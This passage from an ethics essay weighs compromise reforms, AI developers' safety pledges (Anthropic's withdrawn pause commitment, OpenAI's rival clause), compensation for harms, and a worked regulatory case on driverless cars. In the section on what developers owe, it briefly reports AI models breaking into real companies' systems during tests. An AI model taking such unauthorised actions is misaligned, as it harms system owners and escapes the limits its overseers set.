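| The agent may stay out, and a safer version would cost no more | Staying out is permitted, but an agent who goes ahead must choose the safer version | A company choosing between two equally useful systems for drug research |

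## Attaching conditions and settling what is still owed

A developer that defends its training run as a lesser evil has to explain when the evil will end, because a compromise will probably last if nobody has arranged for it to end.

### Whether a compromise leads anywhere

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls wrote that non-ideal theory looks for policies that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective in working towards the ideal. The political philosopher A. John Simmons built on these conditions in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). An AI policy can fail any one of them. A government might slow the AI race by imprisoning every AI researcher, but that would be wrong. A treaty signed by every country next week would be right and might work, but countries won't sign one. A certificate that any model can obtain is harmless and easy to introduce, but it probably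 achieves nothing.

Simmons considers a policy effective if it helps to bring about a just society in the end. A reform that reduces injustice in the short term can fail this test because it prevents further progress, while a temporary setback can pass if it makes a greater advance possible. He concluded that reformers have to know what they are aiming at before they can judge a particular reform.

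The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had denied this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He compared reforms to mountains, arguing that we can tell whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest. Simmons replied that we can choose between two lesser peaks by height alone only if both are on equally good routes to the highest one.

Sen is right about many decisions. A hospital choosing a chatbot for this winter can pick the one that makes fewer errors, because the choice won't limit what it does next year. Simmons is right when a choice changes which options will be open later, as when a government passes its first AI law. Even then, the government can name the next improvement it wants, such as a treaty, and estimate whether the compromise makes that more or less likely, without needing a picture of a perfectly just world.

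### How a small improvement can block a larger one

Reforms that each improve on the last can still get stuck at a weak rule when a much better one is possible. Companies that have spent money complying with the weak rule lobby to keep it, while voters assume that somebody has dealt with the problem.

In 1999 the European Union banned bare battery cages for hens starting in 2012, but allowed "enriched" cages with a perch, a nest and slightly more room. Egg producers who bought the new cages then had a reason to resist a ban on all cages. The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose such a ban by the end of 2023 and missed the deadline, though rising food prices probably also contributed to the delay.

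Whether a weak reform is worth having depends on how much it reduces the chance of a stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some use of AI kills ten people a year. A voluntary standard would reduce this to eight, and a law would reduce it to two. Legislators will vote on the law in two years, and if they reject it, it will never pass.

| Choice now | Deaths before the vote | Chance that the law passes | Expected deaths over ten years |
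|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 20 | 50% | 68 |
| A permanent standard that makes legislators complacent | 16 | 20% | 70.4 |
| A permanent standard that has no effect on the vote | 16 | 50% | 56 |
| A standard that expires on the day of the vote | 16 | 50% | 64 |

In the second row, the standard saves four lives before the vote but leads to more deaths overall than it prevents. It would have been worth having if the law's chances had stayed above 25%, so a reform can nearly halve the chance of a better one and still do good. Over thirty years, the threshold rises to only about 31%. People who oppose a reform because it breeds complacency therefore have to show that the effect is large.

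### Francione and Garner

Animal advocates have argued about this for decades. In *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), the legal scholar Gary Francione opposes campaigns for better treatment of farm animals, and the political theorist Robert Garner defends them.

Francione's argument starts from the fact that animals are legally property. Welfare laws typically forbid "unnecessary" suffering, and courts treat suffering as necessary if it is a normal part of the owner's business. Owners therefore accept reforms mainly when they pay for themselves, as when a gentler method of slaughter leaves fewer bruised carcasses. Campaigners then praise the companies, and shoppers feel less guilty about buying meat. He wants advocates to spend their time persuading people to become vegans. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) he accepted gradual legal change, but only through prohibitions that end some part of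 the exploitation without replacing it with another form.

Garner replies that animals now on farms have claims too, and that abolition in a hundred years will do nothing for them. He also thinks Francione has no evidence that people would have given up eggs if cages had stayed as they were. In *A Theory of Justice for Animals* (2013), he applies the three conditions from Rawls and Simmons. Abolition isn't politically possible at present, so he proposes a right not to suffer at human hands as the goal for non-ideal circumstances. Even this right would rule out most intensive farming.

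The evidence on shoppers is thin and mixed. In 2011 the agricultural economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk compared American demand for meat with the amount of press coverage of farm animal welfare over more than two decades. More coverage reduced demand for pork and poultry, though not for beef, and people spent the money on food other than meat, which favours Garner. Jayson Lusk studied supermarket sales in San Francisco and Oakland around California's 2008 vote to ban small cages. As coverage grew, demand rose for cage-free and organic eggs and fell for other eggs. This gives Francione some support, because shoppers went on buying eggs. But both studies measured sales while campaigns were in the news, so neither tested Francione's claim about what happens years after a reform succeeds, when nobody is campaigning any more.

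Francione's worry seems right for an AI reform that creates only a label, since nobody then has the job of asking for more. An inspectorate is more likely to lead to further reform, because it has staff who learn how the industry works and powers that a later government can extend, though industries sometimes capture their inspectors. Someone who has to choose between two modest reforms should usually prefer the one that gives somebody outside the industry the power to demand further reform.

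### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Many AI safety rules have been promises that companies made about their own conduct. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy's central commitment was to match each level of capability with safeguards, and to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause.

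Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as its main reason. The public's safety depends on every developer, and if one pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were so slow that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone.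 It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, the report must describe what Anthropic knows about them and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

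The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation developers usually cite to explain why they can't stop. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in November it delayed new pretraining by six weeks. But because such pauses are optional, outsiders can't plan around them as they could if Anthropic had promised them.

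Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him up because he knew he would want to be free once he heard the Sirens. If the pledge was supposed to hold against competitive pressure, growing pressure is a poor reason to drop it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

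Anthropic can fairly reply that withdrawing a promise openly, before the situation it covers has arisen, is much better than breaking it once it has. A developer that expects to break a promise should not make it and should say so publicly. By that standard, the mistake was to make the pledge in 2023 without arranging for anyone else to enforce it. But some people had presumably relied on the pledge, including employees who chose Anthropic because of it and officials who thought a law less urgent. Anthropic owes them at least an explanation, and it did give one.

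### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out in advance when the company may lower its safeguards because another developer has produced or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards in that area doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

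Its reason is that a rival's release raises the danger to everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve, since they do less good when another developer's model lacks them.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. 80,000 Hours (2026), in a podcast episode on slowing AI down, treats the clause as a sign that competitive pressure has entered the companies' own rules. The episode's line about cutting corners, presented as a quotation from those rules, is a loose paraphrase that leaves out all the conditions.

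The actual clause has other weaknesses. It only requires a developer to be more careful than its rival, so a developer with a careless rival can still be quite careless. The condition about overall risk also repeats the mistake of Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from each of a hundred villagers. Suppose ten developers lower their safeguards, and each adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, an increase it doesn't consider meaningful. Together they add a full percentage point. OpenAI could fix this by asking how much the risk would increase if every developer in its position did the same.

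OpenAI also decides whether the conditions hold, and it can change them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy, which it revised three times in the three months after version 3.0. Companies ought to revise their rules as they learn, but a neighbour, a customer or a regulator can't rely on a rule that the company may rewrite next month.

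### Conditions that are harder to withdraw

A promise is more useful if outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. It published protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers may publish their criticisms, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request further reviews. These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise, but they don't prevent it from openly abandoning one.

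It also helps to specify in advance what will trigger a pause. If a company only promises to stop when a model becomes "too dangerous", its directors will have to argue about what that means when a great deal of money depends on the answer.

Setting conditions in numbers doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and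 the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

A trigger based on an event is easier to apply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment, and everyone in the company should know when a model moves from one stage to the next. Requiring an outside review before each move would sometimes delay a harmless model, but that seems worth accepting to avoid an argument about whether the rule applies.

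Expiry dates need more care than they usually get. In the table above, the expiring standard does better than no standard because the law still has an even chance of passing. If that chance falls to 20% despite the expiry date, expected deaths under the expiring standard rise to about 83, compared with 70.4 under the permanent one. It is safer to keep safety rules in force and let permissions expire, such as a one-year licence to train, so that the developer, rather than the public, has to make the case for renewal.

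Laws are the hardest conditions for a company to withdraw from, though it can lobby to weaken them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. So a company that no longer wants to follow its framework can legally rewrite it. To prevent the kind of retreat that Anthropic made, a legislature would have to set some of the requirements itself or let a regulator refuse changes that weaken the framework. Developers that want to be careful might welcome this. OpenAI argues that common standards would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage.

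### The hiker who breaks into a cabin

A developer that goes ahead under all these conditions still exposes people to danger in the meantime, and it may owe them something even if going ahead was right.

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard. She breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that she may do this to save her life, and that she should pay for the damage afterwards. She should also leave a note, since the owner can't ask for payment if he doesn't know who broke in.

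Jesse Spafford, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025), explains why this small debt matters to the theory of rights. On one view, the hiker infringes the owner's right, but her need to survive outweighs it. On the rival view, his right never covered emergencies, so she doesn't infringe it. Supporters of the first view cite the debt as evidence, because it's hard to see why she would owe the owner anything if she hadn't infringed his right.

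They usually assume that anyone who infringes a person's right acquires a special duty to compensate that person for at least part of the cost. Spafford thinks this is false. In one of his cases, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends you an email from a woman's account, giving you permission to do something. You do it, and it turns out to be very costly for her. You have infringed her right, because she never agreed. But you did everything anyone could reasonably expect of you, so it seems unfair for you to bear the whole cost.

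The philosopher Renée Jorgensen accepts that it is somewhat unfair but thinks that making the woman bear the burden would be worse, since you made the choice and she did nothing. She adds that some people are more likely than others to be the victims of such mistakes, so leaving the burden with victims would concentrate it on the same few people, while placing it on those who make the mistakes would spread it out. Spafford replies that the burden could be distributed in other ways. He favours a form of luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, which gives a principled way to do this.

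Spafford's argument could help a clinic that carefully tested an AI tool and then harmed a patient through a fault nobody could have found. Paying that patient from a common fund is reasonable. The argument offers little help to a frontier developer that knew about a danger and went ahead, because that developer is more like the hiker, who knew whose window she was breaking. Jorgensen's point about repeated mistakes applies well to AI. If a face-recognition system is bad at telling certain people apart, many police officers, each acting in good faith, may arrest the same few innocent men.

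### What is left after the right choice

Paying for the window may not settle everything. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If you find that two of your beliefs conflict and give one up, it loses its hold on you because you now think it false. If you give up one of two conflicting desires, you may still miss what you didn't choose. Williams thought duties were more like desires in this respect, so a duty you rightly set aside can leave something behind, which philosophers call the moral remainder. It can include an apology or a payment, and regret for a loss that nobody can make good.

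He later described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. The same could be said of an engineer whose model helps someone commit murder despite every reasonable precaution.

Michael Walzer took the idea into politics in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). In his example, a newly elected leader learns that a captured rebel knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, and that they will explode within a day. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order and would still be guilty of a wrong. He preferred a politician who gives the order and recognizes his guilt to one who feels none or one who refuses to give it.

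Critics find this contradictory, because if the leader did what he ought to have done, it isn't clear what he is guilty of. One can avoid the contradiction by saying that he did the right thing but wronged the prisoner in doing it, just as the hiker did the right thing but damaged the owner's property. The example also assumes that torture would work, and leaders who cite emergencies are often wrong about such facts.

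It is harder to say what should happen to the guilty leader afterwards. Max Weber's answer was that he should carry the burden privately. An AI executive who tells interviewers that the risks keep him awake at night is giving the same answer. Walzer found it too easy, because nobody else can tell whether the leader is suffering or how much. He was more drawn to Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill a tyrant's official and then accept execution. Walzer didn't want politicians hanged, but he thought they should face some public penalty, and he regretted that there was usually nobody to set it.

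Some moral failures are trivial and others call for a response such as an apology, but Tessman is interested in those that nothing can make up for and from which nobody recovers. She describes a woman who stays with an abusive partner because she depends on him for money, and so fails to protect her child. The mother may have had no better option, and she may feel for the rest of her life that she has to repair damage she can't repair. If a theory's only verdict is that she chose the best available action, it leaves out most of what happened to her and her child. Tessman doesn't want to give up advice about what to do, but she distrusts any triumphant tone in it. She also cites Bat-Ami Bar On's remark that people can avoid facing an atrocity by immediately asking how to prevent the next one.

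AI companies should be careful about borrowing this account. Tessman is writing mainly about people whose options have been closed off by oppression. The mother couldn't leave, but a frontier developer usually can, even at great cost to its owners. If it could have stayed out and chose not to, "unavoidable wrongdoing" is too generous a description. The phrase better fits a regulator who has to decide which of two dangerous systems to inspect first and doesn't have the staff for both.

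### What developers owe the people they harm

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI disclosed its part, Anthropic said its own models had also breached real systems during tests. These break-ins resemble the one in Feinberg's case, except that nobody's life depended on them, so they seem to violate the owners' rights and not just infringe them.

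The developer first owes the people affected an account of what happened, even if they might never have found out. It should give enough detail for them to repair the damage and protect themselves. Other developers need the information too, as they may be running the same kind of test. A company has a motive to wait until its lawyers are comfortable, so the law should set the deadline for disclosure.

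It also owes compensation, and the hiker is a misleading example here because she can probably afford to replace a window. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $6 billion on a precaution that removed the danger. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

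Legislators can reduce the problem by making developers buy insurance before they start. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has also proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for some of the risk while they still can. Under American nuclear law, each operator of a large reactor carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators contribute to a common pool. A similar arrangement for AI would give every developer a financial reason to care how its rivals behave. Developers would also share some of the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault, which fits Spafford's view.

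Nobody can compensate the dead, and if everyone dies, there is nobody left to compensate. So a developer can't plan to make up for a risk of extinction later, however rich it expects to become. It has to meet its obligations to the people it puts at risk beforehand, by reducing the danger and telling them how large it believes the danger is.

A developer may still owe something to the people it endangered, even if the danger passes and nobody is hurt. Those people shared the risk, while the profit went mainly to the developer's shareholders. If the company defended taking the risk as necessary to protect the public, it has a weak claim to keep all the profit, since profit was never part of its justification.

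### What developers might owe their models

The models might have claims too. Nobody knows whether any AI system is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have and which it uses to train them. Anthropic writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously, under less commercial pressure and with closer attention to the moral status of AI systems. It says that competition, lack of time and immature science shape its efforts to do right by Claude, and that these conditions could be seriously bad from Claude's point of view. It takes responsibility regardless, and apologises to any of its models that it has already harmed or wronged.

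Anthropic also notes that Claude, unlike an employee, can't resign, isn't paid, and doesn't consent as a person would. The company asks Claude not to resist correction or shutdown by legitimate overseers, even when resisting might be right, because nobody can yet verify whether an AI's judgement deserves that much trust. Anthropic hopes the downsides of this are small but admits they may not be.

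Anthropic has also taken some practical measures. It has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. Before retiring a model, it interviews the model and records any preferences about later models, but doesn't promise to act on them. It has given some models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and it publishes assessments of its models' welfare.

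Keeping the weights is the most interesting of these measures because it doesn't depend on knowing what a model is owed. If scientists discover in 2040 that the models of 2026 could suffer, people will at least be able to try to make amends to them. The interviews are weaker evidence, for the same reason a model's consent would be.

One could object that these measures cost Anthropic little, since storage is cheap compared with training and few paying customers will miss the conversations that a model ends. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a cabin once and leaves a note and some money deserves sympathy. If she breaks into a different cabin every weekend, the owners will start to ask why she keeps hiking in blizzards, even if she always apologises. Anthropic has continued to train new models since it apologised to the old ones, and its own products add to the competition that it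 cites as an excuse.

The objection seems partly right. An acknowledgement has some value, because it gives employees and critics something to hold the company to, and saying nothing would be worse. It's also unclear how much restraint would be reasonable for the sake of beings that may have no experiences at all, when people might lose medical treatments as a result. But a company that takes the possibility seriously should be willing to give up something it would notice losing, such as a profitable use of the model, or a training method, that appears to distress it. It could decide in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let someone outside the company judge whether that evidence has appeared.

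## A worked decision on releasing driverless cars

Drivers on American roads killed more than 37,000 people in 2016, mostly through mistakes such as speeding or driving drunk. Suppose a regulator can license a driverless car that makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do but still makes some. She can let companies release it everywhere, let them run it in a few places under restrictions, or make them wait until it hardly ever fails. Whatever she chooses, some people will die who would have lived under another choice, and most of them never agreed to the risk.

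### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, used a computer model to compare road deaths under two policies. One allowed driverless cars to be sold once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other delayed sales until they were 75% or 90% safer. The paper compared the policies across 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. Waiting never saved more lives in the long run. Its effect ranged from almost no difference to more than half a million additional deaths.

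RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of all driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

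Part of the difference comes from the researchers' assumption that a large fleet in ordinary use should improve faster than a small test fleet, because it encounters more roads, weather and odd situations. In these two futures, early release produces a nearly perfect car five years sooner than waiting does. If companies could teach the cars as much in simulation, or with safety drivers aboard, waiting would delay that car by less.

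Kalra herself warned that public anger over a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless car, but said this had not influenced the report.

Companies began running their own robotaxi fleets in selected cities, so neither future came about. This approach is closer to the regulator's middle option and has produced the data that RAND lacked.

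### The crash record up to 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the longest record. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about a third of them go unreported to the police.

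| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83–99% |
| Any injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69–93% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple calculation on those counts that treats the human figures as exact. They account for chance variation in Waymo's own record but not for errors in the comparison. In September, Waymo extended the record to 270 million miles, with nearly the same results.

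Waymo did this analysis itself, though it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

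Critics have asked whether the average driver is the right comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and people with old cars. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compares Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers instead. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which disputes the report, Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall in this comparison but 1.5 times the rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. A single incident accounts for a third of the statistical evidence. If there were three such crashes in all, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, given how much so small a count can vary by chance.

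The report's question is still a good one, because a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver. Waymo says no public source gives these drivers' miles and crashes in a form that outsiders could check. A regulator could order ride-hail companies to publish such data.

She also can't license one company's car on another's record. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that operators publish their data too inconsistently for their safety claims to be judged by a common standard. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

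### Why the miles don't yet settle deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) gives a rough figure of one death per hundred million miles for human drivers. At that rate, one would expect 2.7 deaths over 270 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of driving that distance without a death. Showing that a car cuts deaths by a fifth would take roughly 8 billion miles.

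The figures for serious injury, which include deaths, also don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. All three of Waymo's crashes in the table's first row could in principle have been fatal, and human drivers would have had about two fatal crashes over the same distance. It would be odd if all three were fatal, because people survive most crashes of this kind. It is reasonable to expect that a car with so few serious crashes also kills fewer people, but this is still an inference.

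### The options and the people they endanger

Many people would choose to wait until companies have proved that their cars rarely kill, but the shortage of data on deaths rules this out. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that such proof could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, which the test fleets of the time would need decades or centuries to drive. The regulator can wait for excellent results in simulation and on test tracks, or for a record of very few minor crashes, but the final proof can come only from large fleets on public roads.

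Limited release can take many forms. In 2021 California let the company Cruise carry paying passengers only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour. Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service* reports that Waymo received a wider area and could use roads with speed limits of up to 65. Cruise has since lost its permits to run cars without a driver. The regulator should also list measures that don't involve driverless cars, such as lower speed limits and safer junctions, since these can make human driving safer while it waits for better driverless cars.

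Passengers accept the risk when they get into a robotaxi, but pedestrians and cyclists haven't agreed to it, and some of them will never ride in one. Human drivers already endanger them without their consent, however, and if Waymo's figures are even roughly right, pedestrians and cyclists benefit from the switch to robotaxis at least as much as passengers do. This makes it fairly easy to meet Hansson's condition that a system of risks should work to the advantage of the people exposed to it.

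This may not be true for every group, even if it is true on average. A car that is excellent at junctions but ignores traffic cones might make a city safer overall but its road workers less safe. Children getting off school buses could also be less safe. The regulator therefore needs figures for each exposed group and type of road, as well as for each city.

### Releasing now or waiting five years

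Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region. A driverless car available now would reduce this to 800, and a better one, ready in five years, would reduce it to 200. For simplicity, assume that any car the regulator allows takes over all driving at once. Death is a comparable harm for everyone, so by the miniride principle the regulator should choose the option with fewer deaths.

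| Policy | Deaths over ten years |
|---|---|
| Wait five years for the better car | 6,000 |
| Release now; the better car still arrives after five years | 5,000 |
| Release now; experience brings the better car after three years | 3,800 |
| Release now; the better car arrives after seven years | 6,200 |
| Release now; the car never improves | 8,000 |

Early release saves 200 lives a year for five years, or 1,000 in total. It may also change when the better car arrives, with 600 more deaths for each year of delay or 600 fewer for each year gained. So releasing now saves more lives than waiting unless it delays the better car by more than 20 months (1,000/600 years).

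This margin shrinks if few people use the early car. Suppose it does only a tenth of the driving for five years, after which the better car would take over completely. Early release then saves 100 lives, and delaying the better car by two months cancels that gain. A company earning good money from the early car might well take two months longer to replace it.

A backlash could do more damage. In the case where the early car takes over completely, suppose a terrible crash might lead the public to force all driverless cars off the road for five years, just as the better one arrives. This would lead to 800 more deaths a year, or 4,000 in total. If waiting would avoid that danger, early release still saves lives on average as long as the chance of such a backlash is below one in four.

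Waymo's reduction in injury crashes on city streets is already above the 75% that RAND used as one of its strict standards, although RAND was measuring deaths. A regulator who had insisted on waiting for that standard would now have a good argument for release on the kinds of street where Waymo has met it. Regulators still face the choice between a mediocre car now and a good one later for freeways, snow and companies with little experience.

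### Different victims

The 800 people who die under early release needn't all be among the original 1,000. Suppose the car saves 250 people whom human drivers would have killed, and kills 50 others who would have lived. The families of those 50 can complain that their relatives died because somebody chose to save other people, much as the workman on the side track could complain. By Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's trolley figures, saving five people for each one killed would make release permissible but not required.

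The regulator's position differs from the bystander's in two ways. First, nobody can identify the 50 in advance, and if the benefit is evenly spread, everyone's risk of death falls by a fifth. Second, the state also licenses human drivers, so the regulator can't treat refusing to license the car as staying uninvolved, because refusal would leave people exposed to a danger the state permits.

The company has more reason to hesitate, because its own car would kill people and it isn't responsible for drunk drivers. It may still release the car if the benefit is large enough, but nobody could reasonably say it had a duty to enter the taxi business.

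### What the regulator should allow, and on what terms

If a regulator has good evidence that a driverless car reduces the danger to every group she can identify, she ought to allow it on the roads where it does so. Allowing it requires little sacrifice from her and doesn't violate anyone's rights. If the evidence is weaker, as when a new company's car might be 10% safer than human drivers or 10% more dangerous, she may either allow a small trial or refuse. If a car makes road workers less safe, she should keep it off the roads where they are working until the company fixes the problem. That would give up the car's benefit only on those roads, a much smaller loss than would result from banning it everywhere.

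A company might argue that if the regulator refuses it a permit, a less careful rival will take its place. This argument is weak when the same regulator decides whether the rival gets a permit.

Her permit should require companies to report the distance they drive as well as their crashes. Accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, but a Los Angeles Times analysis found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that counting distance isn't enough if the human drivers used for comparison drove in different places or conditions. Operators should therefore break down their miles by area and road type.

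The permit should also let her stop or recall a whole fleet quickly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that when a Waymo drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company sent an interim software update to all 3,791 affected cars by the end of the same day. It could do this because it owned them all. But regulators also estimated that all of them had the defect. A bad update can give thousands of cars the same fault overnight, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

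California's 2021 permits required proof of insurance or a bond of $5 million. A single crash that disabled several people could cost more than that. The regulator could require companies to compensate anyone their cars injure, unless that person caused the crash. This would apply even if nobody could have foreseen what went wrong. If the cars injure as few people as the companies claim, the companies should be able to afford this. A company that refuses because of the cost would give the regulator a reason to doubt its figures.

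### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

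Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and resumed the rides later in the year. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, Waymo can carry passengers on other streets and test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. It also suspended freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, though The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

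Waymo points out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV was still right not to wait for someone to die, since the workers had not agreed to the danger and an earlier fix had failed. The ban doesn't conflict with Waymo's excellent crash figures, because those leave out freeways. It may do some harm, since some passengers will go back to human drivers who could be more dangerous overall, but nobody has published enough freeway data to tell.

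The failed fix is probably more worrying than the incidents themselves, and it isn't the only one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had passed school buses with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. A regulator should have someone other than the company test a repair before restoring a permission that depends on it.

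### Why frontier AI is harder

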